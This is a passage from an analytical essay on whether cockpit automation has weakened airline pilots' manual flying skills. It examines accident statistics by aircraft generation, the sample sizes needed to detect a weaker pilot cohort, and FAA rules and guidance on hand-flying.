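These comparisons involve more manual flying than most of the airline evidence, and the Michigan students flew whole approaches on instruments. But the comparisons mainly test whether people can read an unfamiliar panel. A student can learn raw-data flying well on a glass display by switching off the autopilot and flight director, and may then need a little time to find the same information on dials. Losing the map is more relevant to generational deskilling, because pilots without it have to work out their own position.

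### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Private flying offers accident data as well as test scores. By 2006, more than 90% of new light piston aircraft had glass cockpits, which let the NTSB compare similar aircraft of the same age with different displays. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) summarises the study, which covered 8,364 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. They had 266 accidents by the end of 2008, 62 of them fatal. Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* gives the rates for 2006 and 2007, the years for which the NTSB had estimates of flight hours:

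| | Glass cockpit | Conventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft in the study | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates were almost identical, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high for glass cockpits. The fatal accident rates are imprecise because they are based on few accidents.

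This is not proof that glass cockpits produce pilots who can't cope when something goes wrong, because the NTSB found that people used the two groups of aircraft differently. Flight schools favoured the conventional ones, which made more short flights and had more accidents during takeoffs and landings, when an aircraft is slow and people are more likely to survive. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft took longer trips and flew more in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. Fatal accident rates on instructional flights were equally low for both.

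The pilots' backgrounds undermine the generational explanation even more. Pilots who had accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft were older, had more flight hours and were more likely to hold an instrument rating than those who had accidents in conventional aircraft. Glass cockpits had only recently reached light aircraft, so most of these pilots had probably learned on dials. They are a better example of experienced pilots adapting to new equipment than of pilots trained on it from the start.

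The study includes an example of how automation can make a fault harder to diagnose. In 2007, a pilot over New Mexico lost the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings when the pitot tube became blocked. On a conventional panel, only the airspeed indicator would have failed. The display showed that the computer processing the air data had failed, but not why, or whether the pilot could fix it. Training on dials would not have taught the pilot how this computer responded to a blocked tube. The NTSB recommended training specific to each system, including practice with simulated failures.

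### Has anyone skipped manual learning?

No group of airline pilots appears to have gone through training and early work without learning to fly by hand. MPL holders come closest, but they start in light aircraft, practise recovering from upsets and land the airliner themselves. Aviation has therefore not tested the generational thesis, which describes a cohort that starts with automation and never does the work without it.

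Newer pilots may have missed a narrower set of skills, such as flying a large jet on raw data, judging a long descent without guidance, or navigating by beacons alone. None of these comparisons isolates those skills with the automation off. Recent research on manual flying does not fill the gap either. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews work published since 2010 but excludes studies that dealt only with training beginners. It cites research suggesting that pilots who have hand-flown a lot in light aircraft often have stronger basic skills when they move to automated cockpits, which would favour longer manual training.

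New pilots might also learn a skill just well enough to pass and then lose it quickly. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring results on hand-flying might not hold if training changed. A pilot who has 85 hours in real aircraft and then leaves the autopilot on until late in the approach has had less chance to master hand-flying than the veterans in NASA's simulator. Airline B's cadets did well in checks after five years, but none of them held an MPL, and nobody seems to have given NASA's test to cadets like them or to MPL holders.

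Researchers could fairly easily compare MPL holders with conventionally trained pilots who have similar total hours and recent practice. They could turn off the flight director and computer, introduce a false airspeed reading, and measure how well each group copes. If the MPL holders did much worse, that would be the first good evidence that shorter training in manual flying leaves airline pilots less able to cope without automation. It would still not show that today's pilots are worse than those of 1985, because both groups would have trained recently.

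## Accident rates across generations of airliner

Fatal airliner accidents have become much rarer over the decades in which pilots trained in glass cockpits have been joining airlines. This is the strongest evidence that automation has not made airline pilots dangerous. However, these pilots had automation to help them, so the accident record can't show how well they would fly without it, and nobody seems to have tested the newest airline pilots with the automation off.

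### The record by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations:

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | Not given |
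| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, DC-10 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1980 | Glass cockpits | Boeing 757, Boeing 747-400 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, flight-envelope protection | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Fly-by-wire aircraft have flight control computers like the A330's, whose "normal law" is an example of flight-envelope protection.

Each rate is a ten-year average. The third- and fourth-generation rates cover 2016 to 2025. Airbus reports a generation only while it makes more than a million flights a year, so the first-generation fatal accident rate dates from about 1981 and the second-generation rate from about 2008. Part of the difference between old and new jets therefore comes from comparing different eras. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they cover the same years. Third-generation jets had one fatal accident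 per 7 million flights, and fourth-generation jets had one per 25 million.

Weak hand-flying should show up most clearly in loss of control in flight, which caused about a third of fatal jet accidents between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category. Fourth-generation jets had no fatal accidents of this kind in the last decade. They had some earlier, including Air France 447, but those fall outside the ten-year average. Airbus also compares the generations over their whole histories, and the fourth generation's rate is still 91% lower than the third's.

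These figures don't cover every failure of flying skill. Colgan's Q400 was a turboprop, so Airbus does not count it, and Asiana 214 would probably count as an undershoot, a landing short of the runway.

### The trend up to 2025

The overall fatal accident rate fell steeply as newer generations of airliner replaced older ones. According to Airbus, jets had 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025. By 2025, fourth-generation aircraft made 59% of all jet flights and third-generation aircraft made nearly all the rest.

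Other organisations also report falling fatal accident rates. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the rate for 2016–2025 60% below that for the previous decade. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), an airline trade body whose figures also include turboprops, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

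A single year is much less informative, as the counts for 2025 show:

| Source | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2024 | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Includes Air India 171? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets | 4 | 3 | No |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by larger aircraft | 10 | 4 | Yes |

The ICAO figures come from *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, which also reports that deaths rose from 296 to 387. According to Flight Safety Foundation, one accident caused 67% of the deaths in 2025.

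### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

That accident was the crash of Air India 171, a Boeing 787, which is a fourth-generation aircraft. It lost engine thrust just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, and 260 people were killed. *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (IANS, 2026) reported in July that investigators had found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism of the fuel control switches but were still examining the thrust control module. On November 18, 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that the final report needed another two to three weeks, according to *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026).

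Airbus and Boeing leave the crash out until investigators establish its cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's fatal accident rate by less than 0.01 per million flights, since these aircraft made well over 100 million flights in the decade.

The other major accidents of 2025 had varied causes. In January, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In July, an Antonov An-24, a Soviet-designed turboprop, flew into the ground about 15 km short of a runway, killing 48. In October, a Boeing 747 freighter veered off a runway in Hong Kong and killed two people in a ground vehicle. In November, an MD-11 freighter lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 14.

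Full figures for 2026 are not yet available. In March, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport, killing both pilots, according to Interaksyon's *Factbox* (2026). In September, an Amazon cargo jet ran off a runway in Miami, killing at least five people. Associated Press' *Investigators hunt for what went wrong after cargo plane crash in Miami* (2026) reported that investigators were only starting to look for the cause.

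None of these accidents is a clear case of a crew who could not fly by hand. The pilots' handling may have contributed to the runway accidents in Hong Kong and Miami. The An-24 crew may have lost track of their position, which would be a failure of cognitive flying skill, but the An-24 is too old a design to be a good example of a glass cockpit.

Even the number of loss-of-control accidents in 2025 is uncertain. IATA counted none, for only the second year on record, while ICAO attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control. With so few fatal accidents in a year, classifying one differently can substantially change these figures.

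### The case for glass-cockpit pilots

Defenders of today's pilots can argue that accident rates fell by more than half in the last two decades, as automated aircraft replaced older ones and pilots trained with automation replaced those who were not. If the newer pilots had lost or never acquired important skills, this should have pushed the rates up. Defenders can conclude that automation and the other improvements of the period prevented more accidents than any loss of skill caused.

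The timing strengthens this argument. Bainbridge expected the trouble to appear once the first supervisors of automated systems retired. A US airline pilot who was 25 when the Boeing 757 entered service in 1983 had to retire by 2023. Almost everyone who flew for a US airline before 1983 has now left, and there is no sign of the accident rate rising towards its old level. This only partly tests Bainbridge's forecast, because many younger pilots also flew older jets early in their careers and nearly all of them learned in light aircraft.

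The small number of remaining accidents also limits the harm that lost skill could do. Boeing lists 31 fatal jet accidents worldwide from 2016 to 2025. Six involved loss of control, six were runway excursions or bad landings, and one was a collision with terrain. Even if all 13 resulted from poor flying that better training would have prevented, that would be 13 fatal accidents in ten years. However, the six loss-of-control accidents accounted for 428 of the 1,115 onboard deaths Boeing counted.

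### What else changed

The same aircraft brought other improvements that could have reduced accidents even if their pilots had become worse. Newer terrain warning systems, for example, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so they can warn a pilot who has lost track of that position much earlier than the alarm that sounded near Cali could. Airbus reports that fatal collisions with terrain were 87% less frequent in third-generation jets than in second-generation ones, and credits these warnings and better navigation displays.

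Collision warnings help pilots avoid other aircraft, and more reliable engines give crews fewer emergencies to handle. Airlines also began training crews to work better as teams, and regulation improved. Airbus itself partly credits training, regulation and safety culture for the long fall in accidents.

Boeing's figures for individual models suggest that the comparison by generation overstates the effect of flight-envelope protection:

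| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Aircraft destroyed per million departures | Of which in fatal accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 2 | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, before the neo | 4 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The 737-600 to -900 have about the same record as the A320 family, although they lack its fly-by-wire protections. They are about a fifth as likely to be destroyed as the previous 737s, which Airbus puts in the same generation. The A320 entered service about a decade before them, so its record includes more years when all flying was riskier. Still, something other than the change of generation must explain much of the improvement. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation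 flights in 2025 and its classification puts every modern 737 in the third.

Accident rates also vary with the airlines that fly the aircraft. In 2021–2025, jets of African airlines had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while those of North Asian airlines had 0.14. If older jets tend to be flown by airlines with less money for training and maintenance, or at airports with poorer equipment, part of the difference in accident rates between generations is due to the operators and airports rather than the aircraft.

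Progress has also slowed. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) tracks "fatality risk", which weights each accident by the share of people aboard who died. The five-year average of this measure fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, but it was still 0.12 in 2025, even though airlines kept buying newer aircraft. A growing loss of pilot skill could have cancelled out the benefit of better aircraft, but it is at least as likely that the easiest improvements came first. One crash can also shift the average noticeably. It was 0.10 in 2024, before the crash of Air India 171.

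Fatal accident rates may also miss small declines in hand-flying skill. Ten of the 36 jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2025 were tail strikes on landing, a phase that pilots normally fly by hand, and none of the ten injured anyone. A rise in tail strikes could be an early sign of weaker handling, but it could also reflect airlines flying more long aircraft such as the A321, which are more prone to them. IATA's accident counts also hide some of the improvement in safety, because inflation has pushed less serious events over a damage threshold that has stayed at $1 million since 2005.

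### A safer system and an equally skilled pilot

The statistics combine how often crews have to rescue a flight with how often they fail. Between the second and third generations, for example, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell from 0.34 to 0.06 per million flights, by a factor of nearly six. Three very different histories would produce that fall:

| Crews' chance of failing when they had to step in | How much rarer such situations became |
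| --- | --- |
| Halved | About 3 times |
| Stayed the same | About 6 times |
| Doubled | About 11 times |

We can't determine from the accident rate which of these happened. A more direct test would compare the accident records of older and younger pilots, but fatal accidents are now so rare that there may be too few to compare.

Defenders of today's pilots can reply that this doesn't matter much. Passengers fly with the pilot and the automation together, so what matters is how safe the combination is. Airlines stopped carrying navigators once machines could do the work, and few people would want them back just to preserve the skill. Practising manual flying on passenger flights also has risks, as when the A321 crew struck their tail at East Midlands. On this view, a skill is worth keeping only if it prevents more harm than practising it causes.

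I find this convincing as an answer to the claim that flying has become more dangerous. However, sceptics worry mainly about the rare flights on which the automation hands control back to the pilots, when the combination of crew and aircraft can fail. Air France 447 had one of the safest such combinations in history, but once the airspeed readings failed, the passengers depended almost entirely on the pilots.

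Automation can also cause emergencies. Both 737 MAX crashes in Boeing's table, in 2018 and 2019, began when a faulty sensor led a flight control system to push the nose down repeatedly, and neither crew regained control. Boeing's regional figures list the 2018 crash under loss of control and the 2019 crash under system failure, so a count of loss-of-control accidents can miss some of the crashes that worry sceptics most.

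The average risk can therefore be low even if the risk is high once the automation fails. If lost skill makes crews more likely to fail on those flights, restoring it could save lives even though flying is already safer than ever. But the sceptics need evidence that crews often fail, and a few famous crashes can't provide it, because crews that take over successfully rarely make the news. In the BEA's review of A330s and A340s that lost their airspeed readings, most crews kept control. The missing figure is how often crews across the industry have to take over, including when no accident follows.

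## Whether safety data can detect a weaker generation of pilots

Even if newer airline pilots had fatal accidents at twice the rate of older ones, it would take about 45 years of accident data, at 10 million flights a year, to detect the difference reliably. Airlines and regulators also have flight recordings, incident reports, cockpit observations and simulator results, which cover much more than crashes but contain little about how well pilots fly or diagnose faults without the automation.

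### How long accident counts would take

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older and a newer cohort of pilots each make 5 million flights a year, and that every crew comes entirely from one cohort. If the older cohort has 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and the newer cohort has 0.2, the older cohort averages 0.5 fatal accidents a year and the newer cohort averages 1, for a total of 1.5.

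An analyst has to judge whether the newer cohort's larger accident count reflects higher risk or bad luck. If the risks were equal, each accident would be equally likely to involve either cohort. If the newer cohort's risk were double, it would have two of every three accidents on average. The analyst needs enough accidents to tell these two cases apart.

Ten years would produce about 15 accidents, perhaps split ten to five. But a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so this would be weak evidence. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also like to have 80% "power", a four-in-five chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. A standard formula gives the number of accidents this takes:

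accidents needed = [(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.47) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The 0.50 and 0.47 measure how much single tosses of the fair and loaded coins vary. The last bracket is the difference between the share of accidents expected for the newer cohort if its risk is double, which is two-thirds, and the share expected if the two cohorts' risks are equal, which is half.

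If both cohorts had equal risk, each would have about 34 of the 68 accidents, and the result would be statistically significant only if the newer cohort had at least 43. If its risk were double, the newer cohort would average 45 accidents, so it would usually, but not always, reach 43. At 1.5 accidents a year, 68 accidents would take about 45 years, and nearly all the pilots would have retired by then.

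The same method gives these results for other differences:

| Newer cohort's accident rate | Accidents per year, both cohorts | Accidents needed | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times the older cohort's | 1.25 | 194 | 155 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 68 | 45 |
| 3 times | 2 | 29 | 14 |

Doubling the overall rate is also a more drastic assumption than it sounds, because many fatal accidents have little to do with how well the crew can fly. If flying skill mattered in only a third of the older cohort's fatal accidents, the newer cohort's rate of skill-related accidents would have to be four times as high for its overall rate to be twice as high.

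Pooling flights worldwide would be of limited help. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025 and an average of six fatal accidents a year over the previous five years, so 68 fatal accidents would accumulate in about 11 years. But Boeing's worldwide list for the last decade has only 13 fatal jet accidents of the kinds most likely to involve poor flying. At that rate, 68 would take about 52 years. Pooling also mixes very different airlines. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while other airlines had 3.09. If the second group hired more new pilots, those pilots would look more dangerous even if they flew as well as anyone else.

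Counting non-fatal accidents gives larger numbers, but the total depends on the definition. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, while Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 101 involving airliners. Many of these, such as damage on the ground, are not evidence of how well the crew could fly. Investigators also often don't publicly establish what the crew did. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports that international rules require on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

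### Problems that more accidents would not solve

Suppose that analysts did have thousands of accidents to work with. They would still have to separate three influences on a pilot's risk. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, a paper on statistical methods, defines age effects as changes that come as people get older, period effects as changes over calendar time, and cohort effects as differences between generations that are not due to either. For pilots, experience matters more than age, and the year they trained matters more than the year they were born. The three are then tied together:

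training year = calendar year − years since training

Because of this, analysts can move a steady trend from one influence to another without changing how well their model fits the data, as *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows algebraically. Here are two invented explanations that fit exactly the same accident record:

| Effect on risk | Inexperience explains the gap | A declining generation explains it |
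| --- | --- | --- |
| Each additional year of experience | 2% lower | No change |
| Each calendar year | 5% lower | 7% lower |
| Each later year of training | No change | 2% higher |

In both columns, a given pilot's risk falls by about 7% a year, and a pilot who trained a year after a colleague has about 2% more risk when they fly in the same year. To choose between the columns, an analyst has to assume something the data can't show, such as how much experience helps. Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes an autism study that relied on such an assumption. It also describes a critic's objection that the same method could as easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

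Analysts can detect a sudden change between generations, because neither experience nor calendar time would explain why pilots who trained just after a particular year were clearly worse than those who trained just before it. But glass cockpits spread through airlines and flight schools over decades, so any decline they caused was probably gradual.

The worked example also did not account for two pilots of different cohorts usually sharing a flight. If every crew paired an older captain with a newer first officer, the two cohorts would have the same number of accidents, however weak the newer pilots were. Assigning each accident to the pilot flying would help somewhat. However, the pilot monitoring at San Francisco also missed the falling speed, and a strong colleague can prevent an accident that a weak pilot would otherwise cause.

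Finally, airlines screen out weak candidates, which can hide a decline among applicants, as it may have done in the European hand-flying tests. During a pilot shortage, airlines may hire people they would once have rejected, which makes the new cohort look worse even if training is as good as before.

### What airlines and regulators already record

Flight data monitoring gives the most detailed record of ordinary flights. According to the US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), recorders log the aircraft's speed, orientation and control inputs, along with some autopilot settings. Airlines hold the data, and in the United States they pool some of it through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which restricts access to the most sensitive material. Analysts mostly look for "exceedances", moments when a value such as speed goes outside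 a set limit.

These data can reveal the effects of training. The National Academies committee heard of exceedances being traced to particular flight instructors, and the comparison of MPL holders with conventionally trained first officers also used such data. An airline could also pick out the stretches that pilots flew with the autopilot and flight director off. But pilots choose when to turn them off, and they probably choose good weather and easy approaches. Those who are least sure of their flying may never do it.

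Cognitive flying skill is even harder to measure this way, because the recorder doesn't record where the pilot thinks the aircraft is. It may log the autopilot's mode but not the button presses that selected it, so an analyst can't always tell whether the pilot or the computer changed the mode. When button presses are available, they can show that a pilot was confused. In 2008, NASA researchers used an algorithm to search thousands of flights for unusual sequences. It found a pilot who had pressed the autopilot switch many times at 16 minutes, four minutes and one minute before landing, and an expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about the mode. The committee knew of no recent research of this kind by US federal agencies.

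Outside researchers also struggle to get the data. A joint US government and industry group sought flight data and airlines' internal incident reports for its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), but could not get broad access to either. Some airlines had become reluctant to share incident reports after lawyers used them in a civil lawsuit following an accident.

Voluntary incident reports contain pilots' own accounts of what they intended and understood, which recorders miss. NASA has run the main US reporting system since 1976 and received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. It removes names before publishing the reports and, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, does not verify them. The FAA offers limited immunity from penalties to people who file reports. It also warns that the reports represent only part of what happens and should not generally be used to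 measure trends.

In the 734 incident reports that the working group reviewed for the 2013 report, the number of aircraft that strayed sideways off their route rose sharply around late 2005. The rise came from new departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth, not from a decline in pilots' navigation skills. The routes caused so many problems that the airports withdrew them. Incident reports also miss errors that pilots never noticed, so a cohort that was worse at noticing its errors might file fewer reports.

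NASA also surveyed pilots instead of waiting for them to file reports. An early National Academies review noted that analysts could link an anonymous pilot's answers to each other and to that pilot's flight hours, which would at least have allowed a comparison by experience. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a review advised against using the results to measure rates or trends.

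Cockpit observation is better for estimating how often things happen, because trained observers ride on a random sample of an airline's ordinary flights. The airline owns the results, but a company, the LOSA Collaborative, keeps a combined database of most such audits. It gave summaries covering 9,155 flights to the working group.

Crews went around on 3% of unstable approaches, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. NASA's 747 pilots also had the most trouble holding speed on raw data during the missed approach. However, the summary does not separate go-arounds that pilots flew by hand from those the autopilot flew, or sort the pilots by when they trained.

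Observers record many kinds of error, including handling errors, and rate how well crews use the automation, which can mean leaving it on. Among flights rated outstanding for automation use during takeoff and climb, 16.7% of the accounts described a crew that engaged the autopilot early to deal with a problem or reduce workload. Among those rated poor or marginal, 14.9% described a pilot who chose to hand-fly at a bad time. These are sensible judgements about safety, but a pilot who can barely fly on raw data could score very well on this measure.

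Simulator checks come closest to measuring unaided performance, since an examiner can simulate an engine failure or switch off the autopilot. Every pilot takes these checks throughout their career and airlines hold the results, so an airline could in principle follow individual pilots for decades and compare each intake with earlier ones at the same career stage.

In practice, the checks are usually too predictable and the records too crude to detect a weaker generation. Trainers told the working group that pilots know the hand-flown exercises well and repeat them often, so the results may not reflect their underlying skill. Many results are recorded only as pass or fail, and the British tests of 737 pilots showed that a pilot can pass with weak hand-flying. Almost every group the working group interviewed thought manual skills might be declining, but few had direct evidence because airlines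 usually don't collect it. A government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, also identified the lack of measurement.

### Why "60% of accidents" is not a measure of risk

The most quoted statistic from the 2013 report is that over 60% of the accidents it reviewed involved a manual handling error. AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills* cited this as evidence that reliance on automation was eroding pilots' skills, and that this erosion had contributed to about 60% of the accidents. The working group did think skills might be declining, but its count of accidents cannot support AVweb's claim.

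The review covered 26 accidents with final reports available by July 2009. It included only accidents that involved managing the aircraft's path or speed and left out others, such as runway incursions, so handling errors were bound to be common. The category of handling errors was also much broader than poor hand-flying. It included wrong flap settings, failing to retract the speedbrakes and mismanaging the autothrottle, so it would cover mistakes by pilots whose skills had never declined.

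The figures for automation errors are even less reliable. The main text says that mode selection errors featured in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26, but an appendix says the group identified only two. The report also found that pilots were "out of the control loop" in more than half the accidents. One accident can count in all of these categories, so the percentages do not show how much of the blame belongs to poor flying and how much to misused automation.

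Even a perfect count would lack a comparison group. Suppose that handling errors occur in 60% of accidents. If they also occur on 60% of ordinary flights, flights with such an error crash no more often than others. If they occur on only 20% of ordinary flights, flights with an error crash six times as often:

(60% ÷ 20%) ÷ (40% ÷ 80%) = 6

A comparison of accidents with ordinary flights is useful only if the same events are recorded in the same way for both. The working group's figures for equipment malfunctions don't meet this condition. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the accidents, while observers recorded malfunctions on 20% of ordinary flights. Taken literally, these figures imply that malfunctions make a crash about 30% less likely, which is absurd. The figures are mismatched because observers noted malfunctions whether or not they caused trouble, while investigators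 listed only those they thought had contributed to the accident.

The report charts handling errors in accidents beside those on ordinary flights, and warns that its percentages do not show how common anything is across all accidents. But even a fair comparison would show only whether handling errors are dangerous. To find a weaker generation, researchers would need to know whether newer pilots make more handling errors than older pilots did at the same career stage.

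### A study that could settle the question

The most promising study would test skill directly. Several airlines would pick pilots at random at fixed points in their careers, such as on joining and after five and ten years, and test them in a simulator without telling them what to expect. The pilots would fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, then deal with a fault such as false airspeed readings. Researchers would vary the fault so that pilots could not tell each other the answer. They would measure how accurately each pilot flew and how long he or she took to identify the problem, without knowing when the pilot had trained.

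They would then repeat the test for years, with the same simulator and the same standard of difficulty. This greatly reduces the problem of separating cohort from calendar time, because better engines and terrain warnings can't improve a pilot's score in an unchanged test. Researchers would also record how much each pilot had recently flown by hand and on what aircraft, and compare cohorts with similar recent practice. The possible results would mean different things:

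| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The same pilots do worse years later | Skill decay |
| New pilots do worse than earlier intakes did on joining, with similar recent practice | Newer pilots learned less, through never-skilling or worse training |
| New pilots do worse, but only before matching on recent practice | Newer pilots get less practice |

Such a study would need far fewer pilots than an accident comparison needs flights. In NASA's test, half the pilots set off four or more stall warnings before they dealt with the false airspeed readings. If that share rose to 65% in a later cohort, testing about 170 pilots from each cohort would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The European airline in the hand-flying tests supplied 126 pilots.

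Persuading pilots and airlines to take part may be harder than finding enough of them. Pilots would need a guarantee that they would not lose their jobs over a bad result, and airlines would worry about publicity. The National Academies note that the US data-sharing programme has taken more than 15 years to develop, partly because it depended on building this kind of trust.

Alongside the test, researchers would also have to count how often crews need these skills on real flights, since a weakness matters little if the skills are almost never needed. Flight data monitoring could help with this by identifying when the autopilot disconnected unexpectedly. But a study that starts now cannot measure how pilots who trained in the 1980s would have done early in their careers, so it could detect a decline only from its first group of pilots onwards.

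## Rules and guidance on manual flying

Regulators acted on the worry about manual flying without waiting for a study like this. US airlines must now train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. On ordinary flights, US and European regulators encourage hand-flying but leave it to the airlines, some of which discourage or forbid it. The main measures are:

| Measure | Date | Force | What it covers |
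| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US rule on recent experience | In force in 2026 | Required | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days |
| FAA safety alert | January 2013 | Advice to airlines | Hand-flying when workload is low |
| Working group's report | September 2013 | Advice to the FAA | Standards or guidance for manual flight |
| US pilot training rule | November 2013 | Required from 2019 | Hand-flown manoeuvres in training |
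| FAA follow-up alert | May 2017 | Advice to airlines | Hand-flying at the captain's discretion |
| FAA circular | November 2022 | Advice to airlines | The same, plus less predictable tests |
| European bulletin | June 2025 | Advice to airlines | Hand-flying under conditions the airline sets |

### What US airlines must do

According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in an aircraft type within the past 90 days to serve on that type. The rule guarantees some practice at the start and end of a flight, but none at managing a descent or navigating without the computer. A pilot could comply with a few minutes of hand-flying a month, all of it guided by the flight director.

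US nuclear regulations set a higher minimum. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. These hours alone don't guarantee practice at taking over, because an operator could spend them mostly watching, but operators must also rehearse specified emergencies and other abnormal events every year.

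The nearest equivalent for airline pilots is the FAA's November 2013 training rule. It requires airlines to train pilots to:

- prevent and recover from upsets
- recover from stalls, including after the stick pusher activates
- fly by hand at speeds just above the stall warning
- recognise and handle a loss of reliable airspeed
- fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recover from a bounced landing

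These exercises cover stalls like the one near Buffalo and the loss of airspeed readings, as happened on Air France 447. How much they help probably depends on how much airlines vary them. The NASA pilots whose training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when they met unfamiliar ones. The additions do not include long visual approaches like the one that went wrong at San Francisco, and the FAA only suggests that airlines practise visual approaches in different weather and light.

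The rule requires upset training, and a separate FAA circular recommends how to provide it. Sunjoo Advani, president of the company International Development of Technology, considers this training only a partial solution. According to Halldale, he told a conference that pilots need it partly because of poor manual flying. Recovery training helps once an aircraft is in trouble, but a pilot who holds speed and height well is less likely to reach that point.

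### The FAA's advice and the 2016 audit

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) was the agency's first Safety Alert for Operators on manual flying. It cited an increase in manual handling errors, without giving figures, and encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when workload was low. It recommended that pilots use the automation when workload was high. The FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* describes such alerts as a way to inform airlines and make recommendations, so airlines were free to ignore the 2013 one.

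The FAA also suggested that pilots practise outside the airspace above 29,000 feet where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Airlines must use the autopilot there to keep aircraft separated. Pilots therefore can't use ordinary flights to practise the hand-flying at cruising altitude that the Air France crew had to do. They have to learn it in a simulator, but IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey of 5,650 pilots, found that simulator sessions seldom cover high-altitude cruise.

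In September 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the pilots' union, gave the FAA 18 recommendations. One was to develop standards or guidance that would give pilots opportunities to practise manual flying, and to cover manual flying in training, testing and airline policy. The FAA chose to issue guidance rather than standards for ordinary flights.

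Three years after the first alert, the FAA could not tell whether it had worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, examined the question, drawing on visits to nine randomly selected airlines. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

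Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, which seemed consistent with the FAA's alert. But its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An airline could evidently follow the wording of the alert while giving pilots almost no practice at hand-flying.

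Training did not reliably make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. One pilot who tested candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake during the test.

Meanwhile, the FAA was reducing pilots' opportunities to fly by hand in service. It had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automated navigation, and seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of such arrival routes between 2010 and 2013. These routes are more efficient and let more aircraft use the same airspace.

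The Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed, but said its 2013 training rule addressed the recommendation. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that the extra manoeuvres required by the rule would be enough.

The FAA's follow-up alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was much more specific. The agency now wanted airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals occasionally, and perhaps whole flights. It wanted captains to decide case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

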